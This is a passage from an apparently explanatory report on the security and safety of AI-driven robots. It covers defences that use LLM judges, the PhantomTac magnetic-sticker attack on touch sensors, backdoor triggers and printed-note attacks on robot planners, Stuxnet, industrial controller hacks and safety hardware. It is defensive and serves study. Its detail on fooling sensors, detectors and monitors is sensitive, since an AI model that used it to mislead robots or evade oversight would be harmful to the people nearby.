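With these judges, PROTEA missed between 5% and 14% of harmful plans. It caught no more harmful plans than the single check, apart from a negligible gain with GPT-OSS-120B, and raised more false alarms. Checking one step at a time led the judges to flag actions that weren't dangerous, such as approaching a bin or wastefully throwing away clean towels.

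PROTEA helped more with three judges that did worse on the single check. On that check, Llama 3.3 70B caught 79% of harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53% and Phi-4 51%. All three did substantially better with step-by-step checking, including on the hardest plans. Losing important items, such as keys or a phone, was the most difficult kind of harm to detect.

The false alarms would be a serious nuisance in a home, and an owner might soon turn PROTEA off. If the test had contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, the GPT-OSS-120B figures would mean that PROTEA stopped about 28% of harmless plans and the single check stopped 3%. At those rates, a robot that made 50 harmless plans a day would stop wrongly about 14 times with PROTEA and once or twice with the single check.

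The tests also gave the judge an accurate description of every relevant object, but a real robot has to build that description from its sensors. If the camera missed the medicine going into the box, the judge would have no information showing that throwing the box away was harmful. The researchers did have a real robot throw away a box with a medicine container inside, but this demonstrated the harm and did not measure a detection rate. They inserted the harm into the main test's plans themselves, so the results don't show how many MuTRAP plans PROTEA would catch.

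### False readings from a touch sensor

Sensors are among the targets that researchers study most. Half of the attack studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues involve cameras, microphones or other sensors. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to magnetic touch sensors, which robot makers use in fingertips and palms because they are cheap and small.

Such a sensor contains a magnet in a soft layer above several magnetic detectors. Pressing on the layer moves the magnet, and the sensor calculates the force from the change in the magnetic field. The field falls with the cube of distance:

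field strength ∝ 1/distance³

Some sensors subtract the readings of neighbouring detectors to cancel interference from other magnets. Suppose two detectors are 2 millimetres apart, in line with an outside magnet. If the magnet is 100 millimetres from the nearer detector, the two readings differ by only about 6%, so subtraction removes most of the interference. If the magnet is 3 millimetres away, the nearer detector measures a field 4.6 times as strong as the other does, so subtraction leaves a large remainder, which the sensor can report as a force.

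Zhang and colleagues exploited this weakness by hiding small permanent magnets under an ordinary-looking sticker on an object. The attacker needs brief access to the object but not to the robot. The attacker must also know which sensor model the robot uses and study another unit of that model beforehand. After placing the magnets, the attacker can leave, because they work only when the robot's hand comes very close.

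The first test used a small robot arm that picked up a paper box. Its gripper closed until the touch sensor reported between 1.3 and 2 newtons, normally about 6.5 seconds into the run. One tag made the reported force too high, so the reading reached that range after 4.5 seconds, before the gripper had a firm hold, and the arm dropped the box on the way. Another tag made the reported force too low, so the gripper kept closing until about 9 seconds and crushed the box.

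The other test used a Unitree G1 humanoid with a sensor on the back of its hand. The robot moved its hand towards a vase and was supposed to retreat when the sensor detected contact. It retreated before touching the vase when the reading was falsely high, and kept pushing until the vase fell over when the reading was falsely low.

The published success rate covers only the tag that made the arm drop the box. The researchers shifted the grip in four directions, one millimetre at a time, and made 20 attempts at each position. The attack worked in more than 95% of attempts when the grip was within 8 millimetres of the intended place, and became less reliable at 9 millimetres. A factory robot that repeats the same movement precisely could realistically stay within that margin, but a household robot may pick up a cup from any side.

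Both robots in these tests followed fixed paths with simple rules about force, not a learned policy. The study therefore shows that a tag can cause false sensor readings and mislead a controller that relies on them. A VLA with a sense of touch would receive the same false readings, but it might use its cameras to detect that the box was slipping or bending. It could also learn to rely on touch when the hand blocks the camera's view.

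The weakness affected all four sensor models the researchers examined, made by PaXini and XELA, though to different degrees. To produce a chosen effect, an attacker would have to redesign the tag for each sensor model. The attack doesn't apply directly to touch sensors that use light, electrical capacitance or resistance.

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the touch reading with the gripper's motor current and closing speed, but they did not test this defence. If the touch sensor indicates a firm grip while the fingers are still closing freely, one of the readings is probably wrong. Friction in the gripper could make a force of only one or two newtons hard to detect from the motor current. A separate limit on gripping force could prevent crushing but wouldn't stop the robot dropping things.

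### From a successful attack to actual harm

The published success rates measure different things, so they don't show which attack is the most dangerous.

| Attack | Test | Attacker's distance | Access needed beforehand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | Real robot dog | Leaflet in view of the camera, distance not given | VicOne had trained the model | Not given |
| Speech or QR code | Real robot dog | Within hearing or view, distance not given | No break-in | Not given |
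| Printed notes | Photographs, no movement | Note on the work table | Access to the table | 5% to 29% of decisions |
| Trigger word | Written plans and one real-robot demonstration | Any distance, if the instruction reaches the planner | Control of the planner's training data or tuning | 97% to 100% of plans |
| Magnetic tag | Real arm and real humanoid | Tag at the point of contact | Brief access to the object and a matching sensor to study | Over 95% of drops on the arm, within 8 mm |

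Liu and colleagues recommend measuring planning success and execution success separately. Planning success is the share of attempts in which the robot's plan meets the attacker's goal, and execution success is the share in which the final state of the world meets it. If a robot planned to pick up a knife in 98 of 100 attempts but its gripper succeeded in only 60, planning success would be 98% and execution success at most 60%. An attack can also make a model produce a dangerous sentence without causing a dangerous movement because the target is out of reach, the robot lacks the necessary skill or collision avoidance stops the arm.

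The number of attacks blocked is not enough to judge a defence, since a robot that refuses every order would block them all. A fair test also measures success on normal tasks, false stops and delay. Delay could be a problem for PROTEA, a defence that needs two queries for each accepted step, or about 40 for a 20-step plan.

The survey also raises the possibility that the same attack could deceive both the planner and the model that checks it. This applies to one of the defences against printed notes, which sends the same photograph to the same model again in a separate query. The second query helped in the tests, but an attacker could try to write a note that misleads the model both times.

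An attack's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. The same notes worked about six times as often on Gemini 2.5 Flash as on Qwen3-VL-32B. MuTRAP's results are high across seven models, but the researchers trained a separate backdoor for each, so the results don't show whether a backdoor made for one model would work on another. PROTEA's mixed results with different judges show that defences can also fail to transfer.

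Liu and colleagues suggest testing first in a simulator, then with real sensors, and finally on a complete robot. The final stage would use low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. Their catalogue lists a real-robot test for fewer than a third of the attack studies, and the true share may be lower. One entry marked "real robot" appears to be an earlier version of the printed-note study, in which the workspace was real but the robot never moved.

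## Telling a worn part from an attack

Unlike the researchers in these attack studies, the owner of a robot that starts to drop things does not know the cause and is likely to suspect wear first.

### One symptom, five causes

Suppose the kitchen arm's elbow starts to swing about three degrees too far. At least five kinds of problem could be responsible.

| Cause | Usual onset | What it varies with | Useful check |
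|---|---|---|---|
| Worn gears | Gradual, on one robot | Load and direction of movement | Reverse the motor slowly and measure the free play |
| Drifting encoder | Gradual, or after a knock | Often temperature | Measure the joint angle with a separate sensor |
| Corrupted computation | Sudden, on one robot | Sometimes the scene | Run the model on a stored image, then reload it |
| Altered firmware or settings | Sudden, sometimes on many robots | Usually neither load nor temperature | Compare both with signed copies |
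| False sensor signal | Sudden, may come and go | Place, or a nearby object | Repeat the movement elsewhere |

A technician can narrow down the cause of an arm's position error by comparing the policy's target angle, the encoder's reading and the true angle, which a tilt sensor on the forearm could measure. If the target is three degrees too far, the fault is in the model, its computation or its input. If the encoder reading matches a correct target but the forearm is three degrees off, the likely causes are the encoder, its calibration or play in the gears beyond it. If the encoder shows the joint passing the target and swinging back, the controller's settings or the gears are more likely causes.

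The way a fault starts is weaker evidence of its cause, because a gear tooth can snap in an instant and an intruder can change a setting a little each week. If twenty robots start to overshoot on the same morning, independent wear is very unlikely, but the cause could be a faulty update or a bad batch of parts rather than an attack.

A firmware file that fails its signature check has changed since the maker signed it. A valid signature doesn't rule out tampering, because the controller's settings may be in a separate, unsigned file. An intruder with root access might also fake a match in the robot's own check, so a separate computer should read and check the firmware.

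### Separating faults from false commands

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, propose a geometric test. They estimate the unexplained disturbance η that is pushing a machine off course, then measure how far it lies from the disturbances that false commands can produce and from those that known faults can produce:

M = (distance from attacks) − (distance from faults)

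A positive M indicates a fault and a negative M an attack. In the simulated example, false commands push the system along the direction (3, 2) and faults push it along (2, 5). A fault of strength 1 lies on the fault line and 3.05 units from the attack line, so M is 3.05. For an attack of strength 1, M is −2.04. The test correctly identified one simulated fault and one simulated attack, though M took about 0.2 seconds to become positive for the fault.

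The test works because a fault and an attack affect the system in different directions. But a robot arm has a motor on every joint, so an intruder who controls all of them could imitate the effect of extra friction in any joint. Roy and Dey acknowledge that their test can't identify such "fault-mimicking" attacks. They also assume that the sensor readings can be trusted and that a fault and an attack never occur together, but an old robot with a worn part would have both if it were attacked.

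Other designs use several detectors. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) builds separate residuals for faults and attacks, which work only if the machine's equations meet certain conditions. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (Li, 2024) adds detectors for attacks designed to escape standard detectors, with a case study on Robotino, a small wheeled robot. None of these three designs was developed for a learned policy.

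### Thresholds on an ageing robot

Most physics-based attack detectors use residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values that also reveal wear. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes the usual method, in which engineers choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and set the alarm threshold to match. An attacker can try to keep the residual just below that threshold.

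A detector on the kitchen arm could compare the hand's position in the overhead camera image with the position calculated from the encoders. On a new arm, backlash in the shoulder moves the hand only about 1.2 millimetres, so a threshold of 2 millimetres causes few false alarms. If wear increases the backlash fivefold, the hand can move about 6 millimetres and the alarm keeps going off. Raising the threshold to 7 millimetres on every arm stops the alarms, but an intruder could then falsify a newer arm's calibration and put its hand almost 6 millimetres off target without triggering the alarm. Figure's humanoid at BMW had to place parts within 5 millimetres, so an error of that size could ruin such work.

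*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes the same trade-off for automated vehicles at an intersection. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes comparing detectors on this trade-off by plotting the greatest damage an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

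They compare detectors that judge each reading separately with detectors that have a memory. A common version of the second kind keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + |residual| − b)

If the allowance b is 2 millimetres, a steady residual of 3 millimetres adds 1 millimetre to the running total at each reading and reaches an alarm level of 20 millimetres after 20 readings. A single noisy reading of 5 millimetres adds only 3, which later readings below the allowance soon cancel. The detector can therefore catch small, persistent errors without raising an alarm at every jolt. But backlash also causes persistent errors, so the running total is much better at preventing false alarms from noise than from wear.

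*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the detection threshold at random each period, so that in some periods an attacker can falsify readings less without triggering an alarm. On a worn robot, the periods with a low threshold would probably produce many false alarms. It seems more practical to give each arm its own threshold and reset it after a technician has measured that arm's backlash.

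Even a well-chosen threshold fails if the attacker can falsify all the relevant readings consistently. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) tested this on power-grid models with a standard detector and a learned one. With both detectors set to allow false alarms on 5% of normal readings, more than 95% of the false data passed both. The learned detector did worse, probably because it did not explicitly use the grid's physics.

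The best remedy is a measurement the attacker can't alter. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), which proposes checking factory robots with camera images, notes that an attacker can change a controller's settings and spoil products while the logs look normal. It recommends independent physical evidence, such as motion or energy use. For the kitchen arm, a separate camera or a power meter on another network would be better than the arm's own cameras, whose images an intruder with root access could alter.

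### How often an alarm is right

Attacks are probably much rarer than worn parts, so even a good detector would mostly flag wear. In an invented example, one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of worn parts. Of 100,000 anomalies, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are worn parts. The detector flags 95 of the attacks and 4,995 of the worn parts, so the chance that a flagged anomaly is an attack is

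95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

The flag is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 0.1% to almost 2%. That justifies quickly comparing the firmware and settings with signed copies, but not shutting down a factory. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one worn part in 1,000.

A second kind of evidence can help more than a better detector. Suppose half of attacks affect several robots within an hour, but only 0.5% of worn-part anomalies happen to coincide across robots like this. If this evidence is independent of the detector's flag, a flagged anomaly that also coincides with others has about a 66% chance of being an attack.

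The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a worm were spreading and one anomaly in 20 were an attack, half of the original detector's flags would be correct. So an owner has reason to take the same alarm more seriously in the weeks after someone publishes a way to attack that model of robot.

### Stuxnet and deliberate wear

Malware can also cause wear, in which case both diagnoses are correct. Stuxnet, the documented industrial case, targeted the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it in a fast, fragile rotor. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two versions of the attack.

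The first version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to operators and alarm software. It also appears to have changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the valves meant to release excess gas stayed shut. The code monitored the centrifuges closely and could stop the attack before a catastrophe. Langner concludes that the aim was to stress the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps long after the attack had ended.

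The second version, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. It was programmed to raise the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it was programmed to slow the rotors almost to a stop and speed them up again, which took 50 minutes. As they slowed and sped up, the rotors could pass through speeds at which they vibrate strongly and may break.

Such damage was easier to hide at Natanz because its centrifuges often broke anyway. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, put normal breakage at up to 10% a year. With about 8,700 centrifuges installed at the peak, that would be up to about 220 every three months. Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, and the worst damage seems to have been concentrated in one part of the plant.

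Albright and colleagues judged Stuxnet a reasonable but not certain explanation for the centrifuge failures, even though the evidence of an attack looks strong. They also considered whether the centrifuges came from a badly made batch, but doubted this, partly because the machines had taken so long to fail. Langner's later analysis of the code gives good evidence of what the attackers intended, but he too accepts that the breakages could have had another cause.

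As with centrifuges, sabotage of a robot hand could pass for wear because operators expect hands to break. For example, malware could open and close a warehouse robot's hand once a second for eight hours each night. That would add 28,800 grips to a daily workload of 10,000, so a hand that lasts 300,000 grips would fail after about eight days instead of 30. It would probably fail during normal work, and the operator might order another without investigating. A separate record of the hand's power use at night would reveal the extra movement.

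Malware could also shorten a robot's life with less obvious commands. It could wear out the bearings by making the arm accelerate and brake harder, or overheat a motor by making the arm hold a heavy object longer than necessary.

### Altered settings on a factory robot

In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on an industrial arm in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. They took over the controller of an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed arm that follows conventional programs, and halved the first joint's proportional gain, which determines how strongly the motor responds to an error in position. When they then told the arm to move in a straight line, its path changed by less than 2 millimetres, which is hard to see but enough to ruin some workpieces.

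On the kitchen arm, a similar change could look like a stiff gear. Halving the controller's stiffness doubles how far a joint lags behind its target. Friction that doubles the torque needed has the same effect, but it also doubles the motor current, while the altered setting leaves the current unchanged. Comparing the lag with the current can therefore distinguish a stiff gear from an altered setting, if the current reading can be trusted.

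Quarta and colleagues also prepared files with false calibration values. A controller uses these values to correct its joint measurements, so a false one can make a motor move unexpectedly. The researchers didn't run this attack because it could have destroyed the robot, part of a set-up worth about $75,000. Instead, they inspected the controller's code and showed the files to the arm's usual technician, who confirmed that they would damage it. They also suggested that an attacker could wear out the brakes and motors by starting and stopping them abruptly, but they didn't measure how quickly this would happen. The evidence for the small change in accuracy is therefore much stronger than the evidence for physical damage.

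The controller's settings files had weak encryption and no effective signature, so a check of only the maker's firmware could have missed the change. ABB fixed or mitigated the flaws the researchers reported.

### Repair access as a way in

Technicians need access to read logs, change settings and install firmware, and intruders want the same access. On the ABB robot, anyone who plugged a computer into the service port could reach the network inside the controller. A remote-service account also had a fixed password built into the firmware, and the researchers could combine that password with another flaw to run commands.

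Factories also use routers that let a robot's maker diagnose problems remotely. Quarta and colleagues found 1,044 routers from one brand, eWON, through a search engine for internet-connected devices. They examined an eWON router and found a way to read its configuration without logging in, a flaw eWON later fixed. The count doesn't show how many of those routers were connected to robots or had the same flaw.

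An attacker can also reach a well-protected robot through the people who repair it. Langner says Stuxnet entered Natanz on contractors' computers and USB sticks, which had weaker protection than the plant. *Breaking… the laws of robotics*, an account from Quarta's laboratory, NECSTLab, also warns about infected devices that someone later connects to a robot.

Mistaking an attack for wear can help the attack spread. If malware makes a robot's elbow overshoot, the owner may call a technician, whose laptop could pick up the infection and carry it to the next customer. The repair may also destroy the evidence. A technician who replaces the gears and reinstalls the software in one visit may fix the overshoot without learning whether the gears or the software caused it. Copying the logs, firmware and settings first, using a separate computer, would preserve the evidence.

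### Whether embodied AI has security problems of its own

Researchers disagree about whether all this amounts to a new kind of problem. One view is that an AI-driven robot combines a model that attackers can mislead with a machine that they can break into, and that both kinds of flaw are already familiar. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that this leaves out an important class of failures, in which each part works correctly but the parts don't fit together. They give four reasons:

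- A plan can match the instruction and still be unsafe. A robot told to grasp a fragile glass quickly may accelerate so hard that the glass slips.
- The same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on the robot's pose, its grip and the friction.
- Small errors can grow as they pass from perception to planning to movement.
- Actions that are safe one at a time can add up to a dangerous result.

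The case against them is that most documented break-ins have used ordinary flaws. The ABB controller had fixed passwords and unsigned code, and Unitree's robots accepted commands hidden in a Wi-Fi password. Engineers also already knew that working parts can combine into a dangerous system. Feng and colleagues describe an established branch of safety engineering that analyses such hazards with methods such as STAMP/STPA, though mainly in hardware and basic software.

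Many of the examples in the survey by Ma and colleagues involve no attacker, so they are better evidence that robots are hard to make safe than that they are hard to secure. The survey doesn't count incidents by cause, so it can't show how large the proposed class is. Ma and colleagues argue that filters can't reliably catch hidden triggers because a trigger is much easier to create than to detect, but this would apply equally to a chatbot.

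A fairer test is whether repairing one known flaw would have prevented each failure. It would have prevented the Unitree break-ins. It would also have prevented the backdoor attack that made a robot cut a model hand, since a planner without the backdoor would have cut the apple. But if someone asks a robot to put a cup of boiling water on a shelf above a child, the model may understand the order and the motors may carry it out perfectly, leaving no known flaw to repair. An attacker could therefore cause harm with an ordinary request. For this reason, Ma and colleagues are more convincing about how harm arises than about how intruders get in.

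Diagnosis illustrates their point better than most of the examples in their survey. Quarta and colleagues could detect a 2-millimetre error because they knew the arm should follow a straight line. A VLA computes a new path for each scene, so there may be no correct path to compare with. If an intruder alters its weights so that it sets cups down slightly too close to the edge of a table, the joints will still follow their targets, so every joint residual will look normal. A test on a stored image could also miss the change.

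## Safeguards that work when the software fails, and the rules that require them

An owner may never learn whether wear or an intruder made a robot arm set cups down too close to the edge. The owner can still protect people from the arm if the parts that limit its force and speed don't depend on the model or on a computer an intruder may control.

Feng and colleagues describe the physical layer as the last line of defence against physical harm, and recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while the robot is moving. On the kitchen arm, this could be a small safety controller that can cut power to the motors, with its own sensors and no wireless connection. It accepts no settings from the main computer, and compares a few measurements, such as joint speed, motor current and the distance to the nearest person, with fixed limits.

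Engineers can test such a short program far more thoroughly than a VLA with billions of weights. But the program has no information about what the arm is doing or why. It would let the arm put a cup of boiling water on a shelf above a child, as long as the arm moved slowly. The robot therefore still needs checks on the meaning of a plan, such as PROTEA. If those checks fail, the safety controller limits how hard the arm can hit someone.

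### Stops, limits and brakes

An emergency stop button usually interrupts a circuit that has to carry current for the robot to run, so a broken wire also stops the robot. Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping:

- A category 0 stop cuts the motors' power immediately and leaves the brakes to stop the joints.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the robot down, then cuts their power.
- A category 2 stop also uses the motors to slow the robot down, but keeps them powered so that they hold its position.

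Category 0 needs the least working software. However, any emergency stop helps only after somebody has noticed the danger and reached the button. If that takes one second, a hand moving at 1 metre per second has travelled a metre. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, therefore treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

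Limits on force and speed protect people without anyone having to act. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, lists how much force and pressure different parts of the body can take. For steady pressure, it allows 140 newtons on a hand and 65 on the face. The kitchen arm's shoulder limit of 30 newton-metres keeps the force at the hand to about 43 newtons, which is below both figures. But if the gripper holds a knife, 43 newtons is easily enough to cut someone.

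A force limit also does little in the first instant of a collision, when the arm's kinetic energy matters more than its motor torque. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms carries 1.2 joules at 0.7 metres per second and 4.9 joules at twice that speed.

In most joint brakes, a spring presses a friction disc into place and an electric current holds it off, so the spring closes the brake when the power fails. These brakes are mainly meant to hold a joint that has already stopped, so every emergency stop at speed wears the disc. Leaking grease can also make the brake slip. To test a brake, the robot can close it and push against it with the motor. If the elbow needs 12 newton-metres to hold a cup up, the brake might have to withstand 18 in the test without slipping.

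### Performance level d

Engineers grade a safety function, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close, by how often its hardware fails dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. The standard ISO 13849-1 has five grades, called performance levels, from a to e. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, but at least one per ten million.

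A limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would allow a robot that runs continuously to fail about once every 114 years. In a fleet of 10,000 robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year, the same limit would allow up to 40 dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause harm only if the robot endangers someone before a routine test finds the fault.

To reach level d, designers often use two channels, each of which can stop the robot by itself. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which is ten times too often. If the robot tests both every day and refuses to run when either has failed, both must fail on the same day for the protection to disappear. The rate is roughly

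(1/100,000)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

or once in about 400 million hours. That assumes the channels fail independently. If 2% of failures affect both at once, for example through overheating, the rate rises to about one in five million hours, which is still within level d. The calculation covers only random failures. An intruder who can rewrite the program in both channels can disable them together, however good their hardware is.

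Relays and brakes wear out with use, so makers give a figure called B₁₀d, the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. Engineers convert it to a time:

mean time to dangerous failure = B₁₀d / (0.1 × operations per year)

A relay with a B₁₀d of 2 million and ten stops a day has a mean time to dangerous failure of about 5,500 years. If malware triggered a stop every ten seconds, the mean time would fall to 6.3 years, and about 10% of such relays would fail dangerously within eight months. Malware could therefore wear out the relay that stops a robot, even if it could do nothing to the robot except stop it. A safety controller could guard against this by counting stops and keeping the robot switched off after an unusual number.

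Nobody could realistically test a VLA to the same standard. Showing with 95% confidence that it makes less than one dangerous error per million hours would take about 3 million hours of operation without such an error. That is about 46 times the total operating time Agility has reported for its humanoids. The results also may not apply to a new version of the model.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

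A safe state is the condition a machine enters after a fault so that it cannot hurt anyone. For an arm with good brakes and an empty gripper, this usually means turning the power off. But many cheap arms have no brakes and collapse when the motors lose power. On other arms, the joints lock but the gripper needs current to stay closed, so it drops what it is holding. The Machinery Regulation requires that neither a moving part nor an object the machine is holding falls when the power fails. A spring or a self-locking gear in the gripper could meet that requirement.

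Locked joints can also be dangerous. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against the counter, a closed brake keeps the hand trapped. The person needs a way to release the brake manually, but releasing it may let the arm drop.

A walking robot needs power to stay upright. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". If a 41-kilogram humanoid such as the Unitree G1 falls and its centre of mass drops 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 240 joules, the same energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 5 metres.

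A humanoid can instead kneel or sit down before its power goes off. The Machinery Regulation allows this, since an emergency stop may trigger protective movements, and a machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. However, sitting down safely requires working leg motors, enough battery charge and software that can keep the robot balanced, so the safeguard depends on some of the parts that may have failed.

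One possible design runs the balance program on a separate computer with no network connection. When someone presses the stop button, that computer has two seconds to sit the robot down, and then a simple timer cuts the power whether or not the robot is sitting. The robot may fall, but that is probably better than letting an intruder keep control of it. Keeping people 2 metres away protects them from a fall, because a robot 1.3 metres tall can't reach that far just by toppling over.

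### A speed limit that depends on distance

A control-barrier filter slows a robot just enough to keep a minimum distance from people, so the robot doesn't always have to stop when someone comes near. The filter otherwise leaves the learned policy's commands unchanged.

The designer first chooses a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the kitchen arm, this could be

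h = d − d_min

where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest person and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The filter then enforces

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ (read "h-dot") is how fast h changes, and α sets how cautious the filter is. The safety margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as less of it is left.

Suppose a person stands 1.0 metre from the hand, the minimum distance is 0.4 metres and α is 2 per second. The margin h is then 0.6 metres, so the hand and the person may approach each other at no more than 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 metres per second. If the policy commands the hand to approach at 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 1.2, but it leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged. In general, the filter searches for the command closest to the policy's that meets the condition.

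| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 0 |

If the hand always approaches at the highest speed allowed, the margin shrinks exponentially, to about 8 centimetres after one second, but never reaches zero.

The person's own movement counts towards the closing speed. If someone a metre away walks towards the hand at 0.5 metres per second, the hand can approach them at no more than 0.7 metres per second. By the time they are 0.6 metres apart, the closing speed limit is 0.4 metres per second, so the hand has to retreat at 0.1. An arm with a wall behind it may be unable to retreat, and then the filter can't keep the minimum distance.

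### Weak brakes and false distances

The calculation assumes that the arm slows down as fast as the filter commands. At the start of the example, the arm must slow at 2.4 metres per second squared (α times the speed). A healthy arm that can slow at 4 metres per second squared can do this. If worn brakes or overheated motors limit it to 1, the hand needs 0.72 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. It then stops 28 centimetres from the person, 12 centimetres closer than the minimum.

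A lower α would solve this. With α at 1.2, the hand may approach at only 0.72 metres per second and needs to slow at less than 0.9 metres per second squared. But someone has to know that the brakes are weak before changing the setting, so the filter's guarantee depends on the latest brake test.

The guarantee also fails if the distance reading is wrong. If the sensor always reports half a metre too much, the filter allows 2.2 metres per second at the start instead of 1.2. It still slows the hand as the reported distance falls, so the hand touches the person at no more than 0.2 metres per second, when the sensor reports 0.5 metres. If the sensor instead freezes at 1.0 metre, the filter keeps allowing 1.2 metres per second, and the hand can hit the person at that speed after 0.83 seconds. Malware that replays old sensor readings, as Stuxnet did, could have a similar effect.

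Feng and colleagues suggest judging such safeguards partly by how often the robot satisfies its barrier condition. That score should be calculated from an independent measurement of distance, because if the robot's own sensor froze on a safe reading, the score would stay perfect right up to the collision.

Designers can subtract a known sensor error from the reported distance. In the example, subtracting 10 centimetres would lower the speed limit from 1.2 to 1.0 metres per second. This doesn't help against an attacker who can fake any distance. An attack is harder if the robot has two different kinds of sensor and the filter uses the shorter of the two distances, but a fault in either sensor can then stop the robot unnecessarily. The filter should also run on the safety controller, because an intruder with root access to the main computer could delete a filter running there.

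### What each security measure would have stopped

Independent safeguards limit injuries but do nothing about stolen camera images or a robot that stops working. Ordinary security measures are meant to keep intruders out. The table applies five of these measures to the break-ins that researchers have demonstrated on robots.

| Measure | Would have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | False firmware on the Hypershell exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner | Commands hidden in a Unitree robot's Wi-Fi password |
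| Secure start-up | A program hidden in a robot's start-up routine | The same break-in repeated after the restart |
| Authenticated messages | Motor commands from strangers to the exoskeleton | Commands from a trusted computer that an intruder controls |
| Separate keys for each robot | The use of one published key against many Unitree robots | Unitree's cloud giving a G1's key to any account holder |
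| Updates | Attacks on flaws the maker has already fixed | Flaws that nobody has reported to the maker |

Secure start-up checks the signature of every program the robot loads when it is switched on. A small, unchangeable program built into the chip checks the next program's signature before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that moves the robot. If a check fails, the robot stays in its safe state or loads a protected copy.

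The chain doesn't protect files outside it, so settings files like the ones Quarta and colleagues altered need signatures too. The robot should also refuse to install older versions, because an old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. A start-up check can also catch a bit flip in a stored file, but not one that occurs later in working memory.

To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the command and a counter:

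tag = F(key, counter, command)

The robot computes the tag itself and ignores the message if the result doesn't match the tag it received. A stranger can't produce the right tag for a new command without the key. The counter keeps the robot from obeying a genuine command that someone has recorded and sent again. Once the robot has accepted message 500, it rejects every message numbered 500 or lower.

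Separate keys protect a fleet only if each key works for a single robot, which was not true of the Shark vacuums' certificates. None of the five measures would have affected the leaflet, the spoken commands or the magnetic tag.

### The Vision 60 and its remote stop

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency, describes three flaws in version 0.27.2 of the robot dog. An attacker who recorded genuine traffic could learn to imitate the operator's tablet and send any valid command, because the robot neither encrypted its messages nor checked who had sent them. The robot accepted remote connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile-phone network. It also gave network access to any device plugged into it, and its app contained login details that could give an attacker full control.

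INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published nine months later, covers three more flaws, in version 5.5.0 of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Someone with a modified app could join an operator's session unnoticed. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Neither advisory reports a fix or lists any of the flaws as exploited.

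A remote stop is therefore itself a target. Attackers can block it, so that the operator can't stop the robot, or trigger it at a bad moment, such as when the robot is on a staircase. Measures against one kind of misuse can make the other easier. Strangers can immobilise a robot that accepts stop commands from anyone, but if the robot requires a valid key, a lost key or a software error may prevent a genuine stop.

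A stop button on the robot avoids part of this dilemma because anyone nearby can press it, but it can't be triggered over a network. The robot can also require a regular authenticated signal from the operator over the remote link and stop when the signal disappears. The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if no such signal arrives within a set time, and to respond only to the intended control units. On a Vision 60 built this way, an attacker who disconnected the operator would stop the robot instead of taking it over.

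A shorter time limit is safer but turns more brief Wi-Fi dropouts into stops. A robot that walks at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in half a second and 4.5 metres in three seconds. An attacker can still stop the robot by jamming the radio signal. The designer therefore has to make sure that the robot can stop at any moment without hurting anyone.

### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

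Standards are generally voluntary, but following the right one is often the easiest way for a maker to show that a product complies with the law. The table compares three standards and two EU laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Wear | Software changes | Tampering | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
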